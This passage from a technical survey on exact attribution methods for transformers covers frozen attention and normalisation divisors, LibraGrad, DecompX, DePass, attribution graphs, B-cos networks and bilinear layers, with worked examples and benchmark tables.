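The credits in this example are large because the terms are large, but credits can also be far larger than the terms. Terms of 3 and −2.99 sum to 0.01. They receive credits of 3 and −2.99 if that sum has a relevance of 0.01, but 300 and −299 if a rule higher up has assigned it a relevance of 1.

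Gradient times input and the ratio rule avoid this inflation as long as every rule above the connection also multiplies slopes. Both terms then receive the same slope as their sum, so their credits are u and v times that slope, with no division. The inflation can occur if a rule above the connection assigns relevance without regard to the size of the activation, as the identity rule for softmax does.

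Chefer and colleagues rescale the credits after each addition. Let U be the total credit of the stream's entries, V the total credit of the layer's entries, and T the relevance to distribute. Each credit Rᵢ in the stream becomes

Rᵢ · |U| / (|U| + |V|) · T / U,

and the layer's credits change in the same way, with V in place of U where U stands alone. The stream's share of the total is then |U| / (|U| + |V|), and the layer has the rest.

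| Terms | Relevance of the sum | Basic rule | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 1 | 3 and −2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 3 and −2.99 | 0.01 | 3 and −2.99 | 0.005 and 0.005 |
| 3 and −2.99 | 1 | 300 and −299 | 0.501 and 0.499 |

Chefer and colleagues prove that the rescaling preserves the total and that both shares lie between 0 and T, if T is positive. However, the rescaling discards the sign of each share, so a layer that lowers the sum from 3 to 1 receives positive credit for the result. The bound covers only the two totals, so individual entries inside a branch can still be large if they have opposite signs.

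Chen, van Stein and Plaat instead put a soft floor under the denominators in UNPACK. This limits the credits when contributions nearly cancel, but the credits no longer add up exactly.

### Why normalisation loses the relevance

Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem for gradient times input, because almost all of the total disappears. Ali and colleagues calculate how much remains. Without the learned scale and shift, the layer computes

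yⱼ = (xⱼ − μ) / √(ε + v),

where μ is the mean of the entries, v is their variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The scaling argument for ReLU networks also gives the result here. Multiplying all inputs by k multiplies xⱼ − μ by k and the variance by k², so the output becomes

yⱼ(k) = k(xⱼ − μ) / √(ε + k²v).

Differentiating with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives

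Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ = yⱼ · (1 − v / (ε + v)) = yⱼ · ε / (ε + v).

Multiplying by the slope of the network's output with respect to yⱼ, and adding over all j, turns this into their Proposition 3.2:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = ε / (ε + v) · Σⱼ R(yⱼ).

With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains, because the layer removes the scale of its input. The sum of gradient times input measures how sensitive the output is to scaling the input vector, and even doubling the vector hardly changes the output.

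The individual attributions need not be small. RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square, turns (3, −2) into (1.177, −0.784). If the score is the first of these outputs and ε is negligible, gradient times input attributes 0.362 to the input 3 and −0.362 to the input −2. These attributions sum to 0, although the score is 1.177.

### Freezing the divisor

Ali and colleagues prevent the loss of attribution by treating √(ε + v) as a constant in the backward pass. The layer then only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number. Both steps are linear, so gradient times input preserves the total. In the RMSNorm example, the input 3 receives the whole 1.177 and the input −2 receives nothing. In code, this means detaching the divisor, just as freezing attention means detaching the attention weights.

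Freezing attention and normalisation also saves computation. On short film reviews, gradient times input took 0.017 seconds per example, and the frozen version took 0.012.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule for AttnLRP from a Taylor expansion. They write the division as xⱼ / g(x), where g is the divisor and the mean of x is already zero, and expand it around x = 0. There, the slope of output j with respect to every other input is zero, and its slope with respect to xⱼ is 1/√ε. (Their proof prints 1/ε, but ε is inside the square root.) The output is therefore

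xⱼ / √ε + remainder.

The remainder is also assigned to xⱼ, because xⱼ is the only input in the linear term. Each input then receives all the relevance of the matching output, which is the same as treating the divisor as a constant.

The derivation supports the rule only weakly because the remainder is large, and the experiments are better evidence. For xⱼ = 1, a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the linear term is 316.2 and the remainder is −315.2. The remainder also depends on the other inputs through the variance, so assigning it to xⱼ alone is a choice.

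### Tests on nine datasets

Ali and colleagues first compared the sum of the attributions with the output score on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and on handwritten digits converted into graphs of image patches. With both repairs, the sum followed the score closely, and they say the remaining gaps come from biases. For gradient times input on the digits, the sum tended to fall as the score rose.

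They then tested the rankings on seven text datasets and two graph datasets, using two-layer transformers for the graphs. In the activation test, they started with an empty graph or a text of "unknown" tokens, added the original parts from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. A larger area indicates a better ranking.

| Dataset | Gradient times input | Frozen attention | Frozen normalisation | Both |
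|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2, film-review sentences | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| BACE, molecules | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST, digits as graphs | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
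| MELD, dialogue sentiment | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| SEMAINE, dialogue emotion | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |

Freezing the divisor accounts for most of the improvement. Freezing it alone raised the average score from 0.728 to 0.777, while freezing attention alone raised it only to 0.737 and slightly lowered the scores on IMDB and BACE. Freezing both raised the average to 0.783.

Ali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pruning test. They removed parts in order of absolute relevance, lowest first, and measured how far the output moved, so lower scores were better. Freezing the normalisation divisor improved the results on all nine datasets, but freezing attention alone worsened them on three. On SST-2, the error fell from 2.10 to 1.78 with the divisor frozen, and to 1.56 with both the divisor and attention frozen. Edin and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3.2 1B were consistent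 with this. Their method made three changes, and it suffered most when they stopped freezing the divisor.

Ali and colleagues also used the repaired method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained here to classify film reviews. They explained the difference between the positive and negative scores and compared the relevance of people's names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive. They argue that attribution separates a name's effect from that of the surrounding words better than a simple correlation between names and predictions would. However, the method assigns a name no relevance for changing the attention weights, so it could miss a bias that works through them.

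### What the frozen divisor hides

To compute direct contributions to the normalised score, Chen, van Stein and Plaat divide every component of the residual stream by the standard deviation of the whole stream. The contributions then sum to the score, apart from the learned shift, but a component that increases the standard deviation shrinks the contributions of all the others.

Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to the stream and another writes (0, 4). RMSNorm divides their sum, (3, 4), by 3.536. The score is the first entry of the result, 0.849. With the divisor frozen, the first component gets credit for the whole score and the second gets none. But removing the second component reduces the divisor to 2.121 and raises the score to 1.414, so that component lowered the score by 0.566 even though its credit is zero. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) found the same omission in image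 networks, where neurons suppressed their neighbours through a shared divisor.

At the end of a network with RMSNorm, the divisor scales all the output logits equally, so the omission affects the model's confidence but not which token has the highest score. Halving logits of 2 and 0, for example, lowers the first token's probability from 0.881 to 0.731. In earlier layers, the normalised vector goes into softmax and activation functions whose outputs do not scale in proportion to their inputs, so a component that changes the divisor can also change which token the model predicts.

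## Complete decompositions of a transformer with its gates held fixed

Applying the rules for activation functions, products, attention and normalisation together makes a transformer a linear function of its input vectors and biases, so its output splits exactly into one term for each. Mehri and colleagues prove this for LibraGrad, and several other groups have developed nearly the same method.

### The assembled recipe

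| Operation | What stays fixed | What carries the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear step | Learned weights | Inputs and bias |
| Residual connection | Nothing | Both terms of the sum |
| GELU or SiLU | The gate, f(z)/z | The signal z |
| SwiGLU product | Each branch while the other varies | Both branches, half each |
| Attention | Attention weights | The vectors that the head averages |
| Layer normalisation | The divisor | The entries, minus their mean |

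The row for GELU and SiLU also covers ReLU, tanh and any other activation that passes through the origin. For a SwiGLU product, the half rule amounts to writing

SiLU(u) · v = ½ · [g(u) · v] · u + ½ · [SiLU(u)] · v,

where g is SiLU's gate and the brackets are constants. Every operation is now linear apart from its bias, so the whole chain is too:

F(x) = W₁x₁ + … + Wₙxₙ + C₁b₁ + … + C_L b_L.

F is one output logit, x₁ to xₙ are the token embeddings, and b₁ to b_L are the biases. The weights W and C depend on the input because they contain the frozen gates.

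This formula is exact only at the observed input, whereas the similar formula for a plain ReLU network holds throughout a linear region. For the GELU neuron observed at z = 1, the formula is 0.841z. At z = 1.1 it gives 0.925, while the GELU output is 0.951.

### One block, step by step

Suppose a block processes two tokens, A with the vector (4, 4) and B with the vector (−1, 1). The block has no biases and uses RMSNorm without a learned scale. We follow the first entry of B's residual stream, which is the score to explain.

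RMSNorm divides A's vector by 4 and B's by 1, giving (1, 1) and (−1, 1). An attention head multiplies the first entry of each by 4 and averages the results, with a weight of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, so A contributes 3 and B contributes −1. The residual connection adds B's original −1, so the first entry of B's residual stream is the sum of 3 from A and −2 from B. The full vector is (1, 1), whose root mean square is 1, so the second RMSNorm leaves it unchanged. A GELU neuron takes the first entry as input and adds its output back to that entry.

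| Quantity | Frozen at this step | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | Weights 0.75 and 0.25, divisors 4 and 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Stream after attention | – | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Sum entering the neuron | Divisor 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| GELU output | Gate 0.841 | 2.524 | −1.683 | 0.841 |
| Final score | – | 5.524 | −3.683 | 1.841 |

The contributions of A and B add up to the correct total at every step.

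### Carrying the parts forward

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, proved by induction over layers that every hidden state of a ReLU transformer is a sum of this kind. Their proof treats the attention weights and the standard deviations in layer normalisation as constants. They also showed that, given these constants, only one way of dividing the output is consistent with all the linear steps. The division still depends on which quantities are frozen. For example, freezing one branch of a SwiGLU product gives a different exact sum from splitting the credit equally between the two branches.

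Yang and colleagues were less satisfied with the bias terms, because the inputs help decide whether a ReLU neuron is active and so affect how much of its bias gets through. A second version of the method credits the bias only with what it would produce alone and divides the rest of its contribution among the inputs. Suppose the neuron that adds 3 and −2 also has a bias of −0.5, so it returns 0.5. Alone, the bias would produce ReLU(−0.5) = 0, so the method divides the −0.5 between the inputs. Dividing it in proportion to their signed values gives 1.5 and −1, while dividing it by absolute value gives 2.7 and −2.2. The signed shares become very large when the inputs nearly cancel, so the method then uses absolute values instead.

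They tested both versions by deleting the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label fell. On full film reviews from IMDB, the second version scored 87.1 and the first 81.6, compared with 65.1 for the best other method and 30.6 for integrated gradients. On single sentences from SST-2, the second version scored 57.7, the first 48.9, and removing one token at a time 53.3. In English-to-German translation, where they deleted four tokens, several methods did about equally well.

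Translation models sometimes produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source text. Yang and colleagues also used the decomposition on the translation model to divide the credit for each new word between the source sentence and the words already generated. The generated words received more of the credit in 50 unrelated translations than in 50 good ones. Integrated gradients and token removal showed the same tendency, but only the decomposition separated the two groups clearly.

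Yang and colleagues applied their method to RoBERTa, a language model that uses GELU, by replacing GELU with ReLU and fine-tuning the model. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this replacement by using the ratio rule. It represents each token's vector as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and passes the parts through every layer. Earlier methods reduced each layer to a matrix and multiplied the matrices together, which discards the direction of the vectors. DecompX keeps the vectors until the final classifier, where each part becomes a positive or negative contribution to a class. It either drops the biases, which makes the sum inexact, or divides them among the tokens according to how strongly each token's part aligns with the bias.

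Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function passes through the origin and never decreases, ignoring GELU's small dip below zero. Only the first assumption is needed for the contributions to add up to the exact total.

### Sharing a neuron's output with softmax

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also carries parts forward and freezes the attention weights and divisors, but it divides each neuron's output differently. It computes how much each part adds to the neuron's sum, applies softmax to these numbers, and uses the results as the parts' shares of the output. The shares sum to 1, so the parts add up to exactly the neuron's output for any activation function, including sigmoid and softplus.

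For the GELU neuron, softmax turns 3 and −2 into shares of 0.993 and 0.007, so the parts receive 0.836 and 0.006, and the −2 part gets positive credit even though it lowered the sum. A part that adds nothing also gets a share, because exp(0) is 1. If 100 other tokens each added zero to the neuron's sum, they would together receive 83% of its output, and the part that added 3 would receive 17%.

The result also depends on how finely the user divides the input. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the two fragments of "Catalonia" received 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together, but the whole word received 6.38 when treated as one part. DecompX's proportional split does not have this problem if the biases keep their own terms.

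Even so, softmax shares ranked tokens better than proportional shares in Hong and colleagues' experiments. When they removed the top-ranked 10% of tokens from factual question prompts for Llama-2-7B, the probability of the correct answer changed by 80.8% with softmax shares and by 59.4% with proportional shares. They call the softmax rule heuristic and justify it by these results.

The parts of a decomposition need not be tokens. In another DePass experiment, the researchers gave models false statements along with a question and trained a classifier to detect untruthful content in the hidden states. Masking the tokens that the classifier flagged raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on one dataset from 10.2% to 25.7%. Masking the input tokens that DePass identified as causing the untruthful signal raised it to 43.1%. DePass did better than direct masking in 10 of 12 comparisons across six models,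 and both exceptions were on multiple-choice questions for Qwen2 models.

### Forward and backward versions of the same sum

The frozen network multiplies each input by a chain of matrices. Forward methods start the multiplication at the input, and backward methods start at the output score. If both freeze the same quantities, they give the same contributions, because matrix multiplication is associative.

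Backward and forward methods do differ in how much computation they need. A backward pass gives the contributions of all tokens to one output. A forward method must carry a separate vector for every token, but it can explain any intermediate hidden state. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compares a backward method with the forward method DePass on Llama-3.1-8B. On short factual prompts, the backward method took 5 seconds and DePass took 15. On the longer passages of a reading-comprehension test, the backward method took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452.

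In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, James Golden (2025) computes the matrices W for open-weight language models. Golden detaches the gates, attention weights and divisors, then takes the derivative of the output vector with respect to the input embeddings. When the model has no biases, multiplying this matrix by the embeddings reproduces the output up to rounding error. A few directions in the matrix account for most of its effect, and many of them correspond to words related to the prediction.

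### How exact the sums are in practice

Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on eight families of image models, including the attention-free MLP-Mixer. They applied its repairs to existing gradient methods and compared the repaired methods with the originals. The table gives averages over seven of the families. Completeness error is the average gap between the total attribution and the output. The deletion test removes the most important parts of an image first, and the segmentation test compares the attribution map with the outline of the object.

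| Method | Completeness error (lower is better) | Deletion score (higher is better) | Segmentation score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | – | 25.4 | 38.3 |
| Gradient times input | 8.3 | 30.7 | 39.9 |
| Gradient times input with LibraGrad | – | 45.1 | 54.8 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 6.2 | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 44.9 | 50.4 |
| DecompX without biases | 199.1 | 42.0 | 53.4 |
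| FullGrad | 11.0 | – | – |
| FullGrad with LibraGrad | 0.0 | – | – |
| FullGrad+ | – | 40.6 | 43.4 |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | – | 64.2 | 67.9 |

Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad, which includes bias terms, reached an error of 0.0 on all seven families after LibraGrad corrected the gradients. Integrated gradients did not, although it is complete in theory. Mehri and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps can avoid its numerical error.

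FullGrad+ is the best-ranking map in the table, but it is not the exact sum. It adds the contributions at the input of every layer to the bias terms, so it counts the output roughly once per layer.

DecompX's large error shows how much biases can affect the total. On SigLIP-L, DecompX without biases and gradient times input with LibraGrad both scored 51.1 in the deletion test, which fits the argument that they compute the same contributions. But DecompX's total differed from the output by 242 on average. If its other steps were exact, the missing bias terms account for that difference.

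Mehri and colleagues removed LibraGrad's repairs one at a time from EVA2-S, a model with SwiGLU layers, and found that biases had little effect on the ranking.

| Version of FullGrad+ | Deletion score | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Activation gate not frozen | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Biases left out | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| SwiGLU product not halved | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Attention weights not frozen | 65.2 | 72.2 |
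| Neither attention weights nor divisor frozen | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Divisor not frozen | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| No repairs | 48.0 | 51.5 |

Freezing the divisor mattered most for the deletion test, as it did in Ali and colleagues' experiments. The repairs also interact. Freezing the attention weights without freezing the divisor lowered the deletion score from 61.2 to 49.9, although it raised the segmentation score.

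### Adapting the recipe to other architectures

Exact contributions can still produce a poor attribution map. Wróbel and colleagues found that the maps of vision transformers show a grid, because these models cut an image into square patches. The grid hardly changes from one image to another, so it contributes little to explaining a particular prediction. DAVE suppresses it by averaging over rotated and noisy copies of the image. Each map is rotated back into place before averaging, so the grid lines no longer coincide. On DeiT-III, a vision transformer, this placed 65.8% of the positive credit on the correct photograph in an image made of several, compared with 53.8% for AttnLRP. After averaging, the contributions no longer sum exactly to the model's output, because DAVE multiplies the original image by weights averaged over different images.

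Many newer vision models restrict attention to small windows or merge neighbouring patches between layers. *HiLRP* reduces their attention and merging steps to four types of operation: linear maps, products of two signals, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of the data. Each type has one rule, and a chain of operations conserves relevance if every operation in it does. Applying the method to a new model only requires labelling each module by type, unless the model contains an operation outside these four types.

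*HiLRP* compares this with a simple extension of AttnLRP that uses ordinary gradients wherever no rule exists. The relevance total is given as a fraction of the output score, so a value of 1 means the two are equal. The pointing score is the share of images in which the highest-rated pixel lies on the object.

| Model | Relevance total, extended AttnLRP | Relevance total, HiLRP | Pointing score, extended AttnLRP | Pointing score, HiLRP |
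|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The zeros come from normalisation layers whose divisors are not frozen. The maps can still be used to locate the object, because a map whose values sum to zero still has a highest point. Since this makes the problem easy to miss, HiLRP stops with an error if any normalisation layer lacks its rule.

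HiLRP's own totals are also far from 1. On EfficientViT-B1, the relevance at the pixels adds up to only 13% of the score, so the map is not a complete decomposition of the output in practice. The paper proves conservation for the tokens inside the network, up to biases and small stabilising terms, and attributes the loss at the pixels to the gamma rule in the first layers. In its comparison of two attention rules, frozen attention retained 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's Taylor rule for softmax retained 0.29. However, the Taylor rule located objects better on one standard vision transformer.

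*DynamicLRP* (2025) applies rules to a network's individual tensor operations, such as additions and matrix products. Different architectures combine the same operations, so a new architecture needs no new rules and nobody has to label its modules.

### Attribution graphs

The methods so far mostly explain an output in terms of its inputs. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also wanted to see the intermediate steps, so they trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace a language model's feed-forward layers. Its units, called features, each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained the transcoder to match the original outputs with few active features, hoping that each feature would represent something a person can recognise.

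For a given prompt, the researchers freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values in the original model. They also add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the original feed-forward output minus the transcoder's output. The replacement model then reproduces the original model exactly on that prompt.

Only linear steps now lie between one feature's output and a later feature's input. The attribution graph has an edge between them, whose value is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. The values of all edges into a feature, plus its bias, add up to the feature's input before its nonlinearity. This holds for any activation function because the edges end before the function is applied. Passing credit through several features still requires a rule, such as the ratio rule, for each one.

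The error terms are also nodes in the graph, but their origins are unexplained. If the example neuron were a feature and 0.6 of its input of 3 came from an error term, the edges would still add up to 1, but recognisable features would account for only 2.4 − 2 = 0.4. A low error also does not guarantee that the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the original layers.

Freezing attention also leaves the computation of the attention pattern out of the graph. If an attention head copies a name from earlier in the text, the graph can show which features carried the name, but not why the head attended to that position. Choosing the position may be the most important step in tasks where the main difficulty is finding the right token.

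### Explaining the gates as well

All these methods explain the output given the gates, but not why the gates took their values. In the two-token block above, A's credit is 5.524. If we block attention to A, B attends only to itself and the stream becomes (−5, 1). The second divisor rises from 1 to 3.606, the neuron's sum falls to −1.387, and GELU's gate falls from 0.841 to 0.083. The score drops from 1.841 to −5.115. This drop of 6.956 differs from A's credit because all three kinds of frozen quantity changed.

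Yang and colleagues defend freezing the attention weights and divisors by measuring the gradients that flow through them. On SST-2, these gradients averaged 0.0006 in size, compared with 10.35 for the paths their method keeps. In translation, the figures were 2.26 and 15.05, so the omitted paths were not negligible there. Small gradients are also weak evidence for freezing, since they can result from a saturated softmax.

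One way to explain the gates is to attribute the attention scores separately. If the query is a sum of parts q₁, q₂, … and the key is a sum of parts k₁, k₂, …, then the score is

q · k = Σₐ Σ_b qₐ · k_b.

This sum is exact once the normalisation divisors are fixed. Anthropic researchers used it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) to find pairs of features that make a head attend to a token. The sum explains each score, but not the softmax step, which makes each attention weight depend on all the scores.

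Jantsch and colleagues instead include the gates in a single backward pass. They call the value vectors and the linear branch of SwiGLU the content paths, and the queries, keys and SiLU branch the control paths. By default, each group gets half the credit, and in attention the queries and keys split their half equally. This attention split matches AttnLRP's, and the method also uses AttnLRP's Taylor rule for softmax.

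On Llama-3.1-8B, they zeroed out either the tokens ranked most important or all the others, and combined the two results into one score. Their method scored 28.1 on factual prompts, 74.8 on reading comprehension and 30.2 on film reviews, compared with 16.3, 59.2 and −15.8 for DePass. A random ranking scored 1.5 on the film reviews. DePass may do badly on the reviews because its softmax spreads credit over the many irrelevant words in a long text. The comparison does not isolate the effect of crediting the gates, since the two methods also divide neuron outputs differently.

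A more direct test varied the share of credit given to the content paths. The best share was between 50% and 70% for input tokens, but only about 20% for attention heads and neurons. This suggests that freezing the gates hurts attribution more when the aim is to find important parts of the model, many of which may work by controlling what other parts pass on.

Jantsch and colleagues also compared their attributions with activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. They used sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives an object. Across 1,024 attention heads, the two measures had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 heads were in the top 20 for both. The rank correlation was only 0.39, which they explain by the roughly 900 heads that have almost no effect.

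When the method assigns credit to the gates, the credit no longer sums exactly to the output logit. The bias terms of the softmax rule absorb about 2.3% of the credit in each layer. At the input tokens, the gap between the total credit and the output logit averages 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input.

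## Changing the network so that the decomposition is exact

Most of the methods so far adapt the attribution rule to the network. The methods in this section instead keep a simple rule and use a network for which it is exact. Splitting a ReLU network into two increasing parts left its output unchanged, but these designs change the function the network computes, which can reduce accuracy.

### Removing the biases

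Without biases, a ReLU network is positively homogeneous, so its gradient times input attributions add up to its output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that in such networks each input's attribution also equals the one from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

The proof takes a few lines. For every positive α, F(αx) = α · F(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives

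α · ∂F/∂xᵢ(αx) = α · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x),

so the slope at αx is the same as the slope at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to x, and its average over the line is its value at x. Multiplying by xᵢ gives gradient times input on one side and integrated gradients on the other.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input can give different attributions when a neuron has a bias. If the ReLU neuron that adds 3 and −2 has a bias of −0.5, its slope is 0 on the first half of the line from zero to the input and 1 on the second half. Integrated gradients then assigns 1.5 and −1, which add up to the output of 0.5, while gradient times input still assigns 3 and −2.

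The result extends to functions that satisfy F(αx) = αᵏ · F(x) for some k of at least 1. The gradient at αx is then αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. Integrating αᵏ⁻¹ from α = 0 to α = 1 gives 1/k, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input divided by k. For a product of two inputs, k is 2, so each input receives half of the product, as it does under the half rule.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes. The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients.

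| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference, with biases | Difference, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases cost between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points. The small differences that remain come from the numerical approximation of the integral.

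The main benefit is speed, because one gradient evaluation replaces the 128 or so that integrated gradients needed to converge. It is therefore practical to compute attributions at every training step and penalise the network for relying on unwanted inputs. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training a ResNet-50 this way would take about 130 times as long with a sampling-based version of integrated gradients of similar quality. Bias-free networks also cope better with low contrast. Dimming an image multiplies all their class scores by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. The ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy when contrast was reduced.

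The design has drawbacks besides lower accuracy. An input of zeros always produces an output of zero, and the baseline has to be zero, so inputs close to zero tend to get little credit even if they matter. The method also requires activation functions like ReLU, so it cannot be used with GELU or SiLU. Removing biases does not make a transformer homogeneous, because layer normalisation removes the scale of its input.

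### B-cos networks

*B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces the linear step instead of the activation function. A B-cos neuron with input x computes

ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

where ŵ is the neuron's weight vector scaled to length 1 and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. With B = 1 the neuron is linear. With a larger B it is nonlinear, so the network needs no separate activation function.

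The cosine factor acts as a gate. Once its value is known, the neuron multiplies the input by fixed weights, and a stack of such layers computes

F(x) = W_L … W₂ W₁ x = W(x) · x,

where each matrix depends on the input. There are no biases, so the products of these combined weights and the inputs add up exactly to the output.

Suppose a neuron with equal weights and B = 2 receives 3 and −2. Both scaled weights are 0.707, the linear part is 0.707 and the cosine is 0.196, so the output is their product, 0.139. The inputs contribute 0.416 and −0.277.

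This is a frozen-gate decomposition like those in the previous section, but B-cos networks also change how training affects the weights. A B-cos neuron's output cannot exceed the length of its input vector, and reaches that maximum only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training increases the score for the correct class, so it turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class. If the neuron's weights pointed in the same direction as the input (3, −2), the output would be 3.606 and the contributions 2.496 and 1.109, with no cancellation. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, notes that a ReLU network also applies input-dependent linear weights, but that these generally cannot be interpreted in this way.

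Exactness alone does not single out this decomposition, because gradient times input is also exact for a B-cos neuron. Scaling the input by a positive factor leaves the cosine unchanged, so the neuron is positively homogeneous. For the neuron with equal weights, gradient times input assigns 0.736 and −0.597, which also add up to 0.139.

The choice between exact decompositions affects how well the attributions locate a class. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) showed networks a grid of nine photographs and measured how much of the positive credit for a class fell on the correct one. On a B-cos ResNet-50, the share was 90.2% using the network's own weights W(x) and 57.5% using integrated gradients. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the share using integrated gradients was 26.9%.

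### B-cos transformers and language models

Attention needs little change to fit the design, because an attention head already multiplies its inputs by weights that depend on them. Böhle and colleagues replace only the head's output projection with a B-cos layer. They include the divisor of layer normalisation in W(x) and remove the learned shift. Like other frozen-gate methods, theirs gives no credit to the queries and keys.

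The cost in ImageNet accuracy depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

| Network | B-cos accuracy | Difference from the standard network, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 79.5% | −1.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6% | −2.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 77.5% | −5.0 |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 |
| Vision transformer, base | 74.4% | −0.9 |
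| Vision transformer, base, with four initial convolutions | 77.1% | +0.3 |

The loss is large for the smallest transformer and nearly disappears for bigger ones. Böhle and colleagues note that other researchers had carefully tuned the longer training procedure for standard ConvNeXt models, which may explain part of the gap for ConvNeXt.

A network without biases can still learn a substitute for them. Some B-cos networks used the edges of the image, which are present in every photograph, to raise the scores of all classes, and then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The attributions correctly highlighted the edges, but they were hard to interpret. Changing the training targets for the wrong classes fixed this. In the vision transformers, part of the output cannot be attributed to any pixel because it comes from learned position vectors that the network adds to the image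 patches.

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) converts trained language models such as BERT instead of starting from scratch. It removes the biases and the tanh in the final classifier, replaces the linear steps with B-cos layers at B = 1.5, and fine-tunes the result on a classification task. For BERT, accuracy fell by about one point or less on news topics and hate speech, but from 94.1% to 89.9% on IMDB film reviews. Further pre-training before fine-tuning raised the IMDB figure to 91.8%.

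Wang and colleagues then masked the tokens with the highest attributions and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability. On IMDB, the B-cos attributions scored 75.3, while the best method on ordinary BERT scored 58.3. Part of this gain comes from the model rather than the attribution rule, since LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for randomly masked texts, also rose from 51.5 on ordinary BERT to 70.1 on B-cos BERT. They also joined texts from different classes and checked whether the attributions fell on the right text. B-cos attributions did best on two datasets, but on IMDB, Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT scored slightly higher, at 71.3 against 70.3.

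A high B can make the model itself worse. Among hate-speech test examples that contain the word "black", 49.0% are labeled positive. Ordinary BERT classified 52.9% of them as positive, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 classified 56.9%, and the model with B = 2.5 classified 73.5%. Wang and colleagues explain that a larger B makes the model rely on fewer tokens, which can strengthen misleading associations it learns from the training data. They tested only models that classify text, not models that generate it.

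### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU. Each unit multiplies two linear functions of the input, (wᵀx) · (vᵀx), so there is no curved function to approximate or freeze. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, write the unit as a quadratic form:

xᵀQx, with Q = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ).

The matrix Q has one entry for each pair of inputs and depends only on the weights. A weighted sum of units is also a quadratic form, so any chosen direction in the layer's output has such a matrix. Because Q is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and

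xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(e₂ᵀx)² + …

Each eigenvector is a pattern of inputs, and its eigenvalue gives the strength and sign of the pattern's effect.

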